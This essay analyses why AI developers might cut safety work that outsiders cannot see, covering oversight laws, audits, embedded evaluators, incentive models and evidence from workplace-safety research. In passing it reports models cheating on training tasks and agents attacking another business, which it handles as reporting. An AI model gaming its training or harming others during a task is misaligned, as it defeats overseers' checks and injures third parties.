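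Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models and where that monitoring falls short. Williams and Freund welcome such reports but object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval. Williams and Freund also suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would give reviewers a figure to check, though Anthropic would first have to define which staff counted.

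### Who could check the work

Governments and companies have proposed several ways to check safety work, but few bind developers yet. In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Who sees what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The public sees safety policies and reports on new models. The state also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
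| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office receives detailed reports. The public may see summaries | Voluntary, but a way to meet duties already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public sees safety policies, and the state receives incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' audits | Auditors examine the developer | Begin in 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside the company with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI pledged them in September 2026, with no legal duty |
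| White House accord | The company's own controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | Six companies signed in September 2026, but nobody can enforce it in court |

California and New York mainly require developers to describe their precautions and report failures. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. These rules help rivals learn about serious accidents, but they don't require a company to publish how much computing power or staff time it devotes to safety. A company could cut its safety research in half and still comply, as long as it kept to its published policy.

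The European code comes closer to measuring effort. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it sets no minimum. The AI Office can ask for evidence that rivals never see. It could penalise a company that breaks the AI Act, but a rival deciding how careful to be would have to trust the office to notice violations. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

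Audits could reassure rivals more directly, depending on what the auditor may inspect and publish. An auditor who reads just a company's written procedures can confirm only that they exist. To check the effort behind them, the auditor would need computing records, staff assignments and the dates when testers received each version of a model. Illinois' audits are more than a year away, and several generations of models may appear before then.

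Embedded evaluators could check a company's safety measures as they happen. Anthropic now requires a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could see when training ends and when the research begins, which outsiders can't. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which would make it harder to hide a breach of the rule.

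An evaluator could also publish facts about safety effort without revealing capability. It might confirm that a company kept to the 14-day wait, or gave its testers six weeks with the final version, but withhold the test scores. Rivals would then have the information they need to keep an agreement, without learning about capabilities in a way that could tempt them to cut corners in a close and decisive race. By contrast, METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace gave rivals more information about capability than about safety effort.

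This depends on the evaluators being independent. A company that invites evaluators can choose them, limit their access or end the arrangement. Rivals have little reason to believe a report the company could have suppressed. Amodei now wants federal law to require embedded evaluators, along with testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. UA.News quotes him as saying that legislation is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance".

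The White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. Its outside auditors could still be useful if they apply the same definitions at every company and publish what they find. But a company that stopped cooperating would face no legal penalty, and its rivals might not find out until its next audit was overdue.

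## Working out which costs are penalised and which are cut

Customers are most likely to leave over a safety cost if they can notice it, blame it on safety and find a supplier that doesn't impose it. If any of these conditions is missing, the developer is less likely to lose customers, but it may also find it easier to cut the safety work behind the cost without anyone noticing.

### Who can see each cost

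The table applies these tests to each kind of cost. "Investors" means shareholders without a board seat.

| Cost and observer | Can they detect it? | Can they attribute it to safety? | Can they compare it between developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark loss: users | Partly: they see the score, but not the score without safety work | No: they have only the finished model | No: other developers' losses are hidden too |
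| Benchmark loss: investors | Partly: they read the same scores | No: developers rarely publish tests with and without safeguards | No: they would need those tests from every developer |
| Benchmark loss: rivals | Partly: they can run many more tests | Partly: they know what similar training did to their own models | Partly: they know their own loss |
| Refusals: users | Yes: the model declines while they wait | Yes: most refusals cite a policy, though a hidden safeguard looks like a bad answer | Yes: they can try the same request elsewhere |
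| Refusals: investors | Yes: anyone can try the product | Partly: they can trace a refusal to a policy, but not a lost sale to a refusal | Partly: developers publish rates from different tests |
| Refusals: rivals | Yes: they can send thousands of prompts | Yes: they run similar safeguards themselves | Yes: they can give every model the same test |
| Delay: users | Partly: they need to know the original date | No: they have only the developer's explanation | No: they don't know other developers' schedules |
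| Delay: investors | Partly: a few see internal schedules | Partly: those few can ask which team finished last | No: other companies' schedules are private |
| Delay: rivals | Partly: they can guess from their own timetable | No: a bug or chip shortage leaves the same gap | Partly: they know how long their own tests take |
| Research computing: users | No: a cut leaves today's product unchanged | No: they have seen nothing to attribute | No: they have no figures |
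| Research computing: investors | Partly: accounts may give the total, but seldom safety's share | No: much of the work serves both safety and sales | No: companies define safety differently |
| Research computing: rivals | Partly: a recruit may know one team's share | Partly: the recruit knows what that team did | Partly: they can set that share against their own |
| Staff: users | No: the product runs the same with fewer researchers | No: they have seen nothing to attribute | No: they have no figures |
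| Staff: investors | Partly: the press reports departures and closed teams | No: a closed team's work may continue elsewhere | No: companies count safety staff differently |
| Staff: rivals | Partly: they hire people who leave | Partly: recruits know what their colleagues worked on | Partly: they know the size of their own teams |
| Running cost: users | Partly: they notice price and speed | No: chip prices affect both | No: no service lists safeguards separately on the bill |
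| Running cost: investors | No: accounts combine it with other computing | No: they can't separate it from the total | No: other companies' accounts have the same gap |
| Running cost: rivals | Partly: some developers publish figures | Partly: those figures cover only certain safeguards | Partly: they can build a similar safeguard and measure it |

Refusals are the only cost that users can detect, attribute and compare, so they carry the clearest risk of a competitive penalty. A lower test score is harder to interpret, even when the drop is large. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* describes how Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier after a 19-day suspension linked to US export controls. BridgeMind, which tests models on coding, reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks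 to a weaker model. Most users lack scores from before and after such a change, and nobody had independently verified BridgeMind's.

Customers don't penalise a loss of capability in a model they never use. Leike's example is an AI system that does alignment research inside a company. Suppose this research would take computing worth 1% of a new model's development cost, and making the research system safe adds 1,000% to that. The total is then 11% of the development cost, which Leike thinks a company might accept because the system has no competitors. But customers also wouldn't notice if the company dropped the research, and saving 11% of a development budget is tempting.

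### Why effort moves to the work that gets measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why people neglect work that their employer can't measure. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

The same reasoning applies to a research manager who spends c hours a week on capability, which shows up in benchmark scores, and s hours on safety, which nobody can measure. The company pays a fixed salary f plus a bonus of a dollars per point of measured capability. If each hour of capability work adds one point on average, the manager's expected pay is

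f + a × c

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some limit and need a reward to go beyond it. Suppose the limit is 40 hours, and working more or less than that has a personal cost, in dollars, of

½ × (c + s − 40)²

With no bonus, the manager works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. The company can ask for 25 hours of capability work and 15 of safety work, and get both. With a bonus of $5 per hour of capability work, each hour moved from safety to capability earns the manager another $5 for no extra effort. The manager therefore spends all their time on capability, working 45 hours and stopping when the extra pay only just makes up for the effort of another hour. A bonus of five cents per hour would also eliminate the safety work.

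Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task well.

The manager drops safety work completely only because the example assumes no preference between the two tasks. Many safety researchers do care which they do. Suppose the first hour of safety work gives the manager satisfaction worth $20, and each further hour is worth $1 less. The manager now does safety work until another hour is worth no more than the bonus, so

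s = 20 − a

c = 20 + 2a

Without a bonus for capability work, the manager spends 20 hours each on safety and capability. A $5 bonus reduces safety work to 15 hours and raises capability work to 30. Safety work stops only when the bonus reaches $20. Hiring people who care about safety therefore protects safety work, but less well as the reward for capability grows.

The example also assumes that time spent on one task doesn't help with the other. If it does, rewarding capability can increase safety too. For instance, Anthropic probably improved both safety and performance when it repaired training tasks that its models could cheat on.

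The assumption that the employer wants the safety work done is more doubtful. If a board cares only about sales, changing how it pays managers won't help. The same reasoning then applies to the whole company, because customers and investors reward it for capability they can see and nobody can pay it a fixed salary instead.

For an employer that does want safety work, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. One is to restrict the competing activity, which an AI company could do by setting a minimum testing period that managers can't shorten. The other is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so nobody has to choose between them.

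The second remedy is relevant to the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies. OpenAI told The Next Web on 18 August 2026 that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety. Their jobs are still separate from product work if they work only on safety, but the model predicts that safety will suffer if they also have product deadlines.

### When a cut pays

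Let S be the amount a company saves by cutting safety work, L its loss if outsiders discover the cut, and p the chance that they do. The cut pays if

S > p × L

or, equivalently, if p is below S/L. For example, if a company saves $50 million and would lose $300 million on discovery, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $15 million and the company comes out $35 million ahead. At 80%, the expected loss is $240 million and the cut leaves it $190 million worse off. The same cut can therefore make financial sense in long-term research, where outsiders see little, and be a serious mistake in something customers use every day.

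This calculation leaves out accidents, which can cost the company money even if nobody learns about the cut. Suppose the cut adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the company $2 billion. The expected cost is $20 million, so the threshold falls to (50 − 20)/300, or 10%. Harm to other people counts here only if the company has to pay for it.

The chance of discovery also grows with time. If a company makes a one-time saving of $50 million and faces a 5% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery within four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, which is above the original threshold. An executive who expects to leave after two years might count only the roughly 10% chance of discovery before then.

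L is the hardest figure to estimate. OpenAI's failure to supply the computing power it had promised for superalignment research became public in May 2024, yet the company's total computing power grew rapidly that year. That growth might have been faster without the bad publicity, but discovery evidently didn't stop OpenAI from raising money or buying chips. If L is smaller than S, a company gains from the cut even if discovery is certain.

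### When users welcome the cut

Discovery can even benefit a company if the cut removes a safeguard that annoys people. L is then negative, and a higher chance of discovery makes the cut more attractive. Suppose removing a filter saves $5 million in running costs and would bring in $40 million of new business if customers found out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected gain is $7 million. At 80%, it is $37 million, so the company would do best to announce the change.

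Some customers may prefer a cautious supplier. If news of the cut would attract $40 million of business but drive away $60 million, the net loss, L, is $20 million, and the cut pays only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. A developer that sells mainly to banks might therefore keep a filter that one selling to hobbyists would remove.

Users who object to a hidden safeguard can still want it removed after the company discloses it. When Anthropic agreed to make its hidden restriction on Fable 5 visible, Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wrote that dropping the restriction entirely would be much better. Disclosure alone won't protect a safeguard from such customers, so the company needs another reason to keep it, such as a law or the expected cost of an accident.

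### How developers have reduced visible costs

If customers punish visible costs, developers can be expected to try to reduce them, either by finding better methods or by weakening their safeguards. Anthropic has done this with Fable 5's biology restrictions. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

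It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In August it reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now help people with lab results and symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

The announcement suggests that the new classifier is both more accurate and less cautious. Anthropic said it was better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, but the company had also narrowed the margin within which it blocked requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and risky research, but did not say how often the classifier missed such requests before and after the change. If the share of dangerous requests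 it missed had tripled from 1% to 3%, users would still see the same 85% improvement. A board member should ask for both error rates.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users are now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose the old system blocked 100 harmless requests, 45 of which were searches for vulnerabilities, and the new one blocks 40. The rule change would then account for 45 of the 60 fewer blocks, and better accuracy for only 15.

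Some visible costs have risen. Fable 5 returned from suspension with a safeguard that Anthropic warned might block legitimate coding tasks, so government pressure can outweigh customers' complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced pauses and delays that they could have tried to keep quiet. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents or security concerns that had already drawn attention to the company, which would have made secrecy riskier. Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger, so it is harder to explain by the risk of discovery.

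Developers also have reason to reduce costs that customers can't see. Anthropic cut the computing needed for its weapons classifiers from about 24% of the cost of running a model to about 1%. The company pays for that computing whether or not anyone else can see the cost. When a developer cuts a cost by improving its methods, that is therefore weak evidence that it acted because the cost was visible, while loosening rules on something customers complain about is stronger evidence.

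### Whether hidden work suffers when resources are tight

If outsiders can't see safety work, companies are probably more likely to cut it when they are short of money, chips or staff. Other industries offer a better test of this than AI does, because they record injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, compared injury rates at American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with an increase in injuries the next year equal to 5.6% of the average rate. Companies with more debt might differ in other ways, so they also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when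 they had less.

Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety, so they infer cuts from injuries. An earlier study found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of money may cut spending in ways that raise the risk of injury but don't break a rule. If so, inspections could miss these cuts.

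A company with plenty of money can neglect safety too. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines using three decades of prices for 16 metals. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. The mine had more money for safety, but every hour spent on training or maintenance cost it more in lost output.

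Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at mines with the same owner. When the price of one mine's metal rose, the owner had more cash to spend at its other mines, but the output of those mines was worth no more than before. Injuries at the other mines fell, so extra money improved safety when it didn't also make workers' time more valuable.

Leading AI developers look more like a mine during a price boom than a company short of cash. They can raise a lot of money, but chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and using them for safety means giving up other valuable work. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power while the company was growing rapidly, which fits this pattern.

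OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 is weaker evidence. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety with research in July as its head of safety left. The Next Web describes later changes to the Preparedness team as part of a streamlining before a stock market listing, at a time when OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. But the company was also cutting commercial projects, including its video app Sora, and nobody on the team appears to have lost a job. Outsiders don't know how much time people spent on safety before and after the changes, so they can't tell whether the total fell.

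Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and related work doesn't fit the prediction. It began in April 2026, in a quarter when revenue more than doubled and the engineers' time was presumably very valuable. Anthropic didn't disclose the move until 31 August, so it can't have been seeking immediate public credit. Rapid growth may also have given the company more to lose from a security failure, which could explain the move.

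The evidence from AI therefore supports the prediction about visible costs better than the one about hidden effort, which relies heavily on one well-documented case at OpenAI and on studies of physical injuries. AI safety research has no equivalent of an injury log, and a company could neglect the research for years before anything went wrong.

### How far staff, courts and accidents protect hidden work

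Employees are probably the strongest protection for hidden safety work, because they can see cuts that outsiders can't. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay about the company's safety culture. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI at the same time, agreed that the company had not adopted enough professional safety practice from other fields, a problem that outsiders could not have found by counting safety staff.

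Cuts that many employees know about are more likely to be discovered, even if each employee is unlikely to speak out. If 25 people know about a cut and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. That is above the one-in-six threshold in the earlier example. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of revealing the cut, the chance of discovery falls to 12%, which is below the threshold, and the cut becomes profitable.

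OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could have that effect. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, without giving details.

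Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Colleagues who believe the researchers may become more cautious about talking to outside reviewers, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. But the dismissals led the three to publish their concerns, so punishing staff can also bring a dispute into the open.

Liability gives a company another reason to keep up its safety work, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal records. But someone usually has to be harmed first and then link the harm to the company's conduct. This is easier when a faulty agent empties a customer's bank account than when a company cancels research on future systems, because the cancellation has no identifiable victim.

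Accidents can expose cuts that nobody reported. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, US investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which they linked to cost-cutting. The attack on Hugging Face similarly brought outside investigators into OpenAI. The prospect of such an investigation should discourage companies from cutting security work whose neglect could soon cause an accident, but it protects long-term research much less. An investigation also exposes the cut only after the harm has happened.

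### The cuts nobody has discovered

Any list of known cuts leaves out the ones companies managed to hide. Suppose AI developers make 100 cuts, of which 80 have a 5% chance of discovery and 20 have an 80% chance. Outsiders can expect to learn of four from the first group and 16 from the second. Hard-to-find cuts make up 80% of the total but only 20% of the known cases. Someone studying those cases would overestimate how often cuts are discovered.

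*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, its other clients came under much closer scrutiny from new auditors, investors and the press. The paper compares how often misconduct that began before the scandal came to light at these companies and at others. If misconduct was equally common in both groups, the difference shows how much normally stays hidden. For example, if fraud came to light at 6% of the closely examined companies and 2% of the rest, normal scrutiny finds at most a third of it.

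Their best estimate was that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This implies between one and three undiscovered frauds for every known one. We can't assume the same figure for safety cuts. A smaller share of these may come to light, because cutting safety research is usually legal and nobody has a routine duty to report it, whereas fraud is illegal and auditors look for it. However, leading AI companies attract unusual attention from journalists and former staff, which tends to raise the share.

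The investigations at OpenAI can't provide a similar estimate, because they followed an incident. A company whose agents have just attacked another business may already have had weaker safeguards than its rivals. Dyck and colleagues, by contrast, could cite earlier research showing that Andersen's clients were no more prone to accounting problems than other companies. To get a fair comparison in AI, reviewers would have to choose developers at random, examine their staffing and computing records, and check how many of the cuts they found were already public. They would also find increases in safety work that companies had never announced, which are also missing from the known cases.
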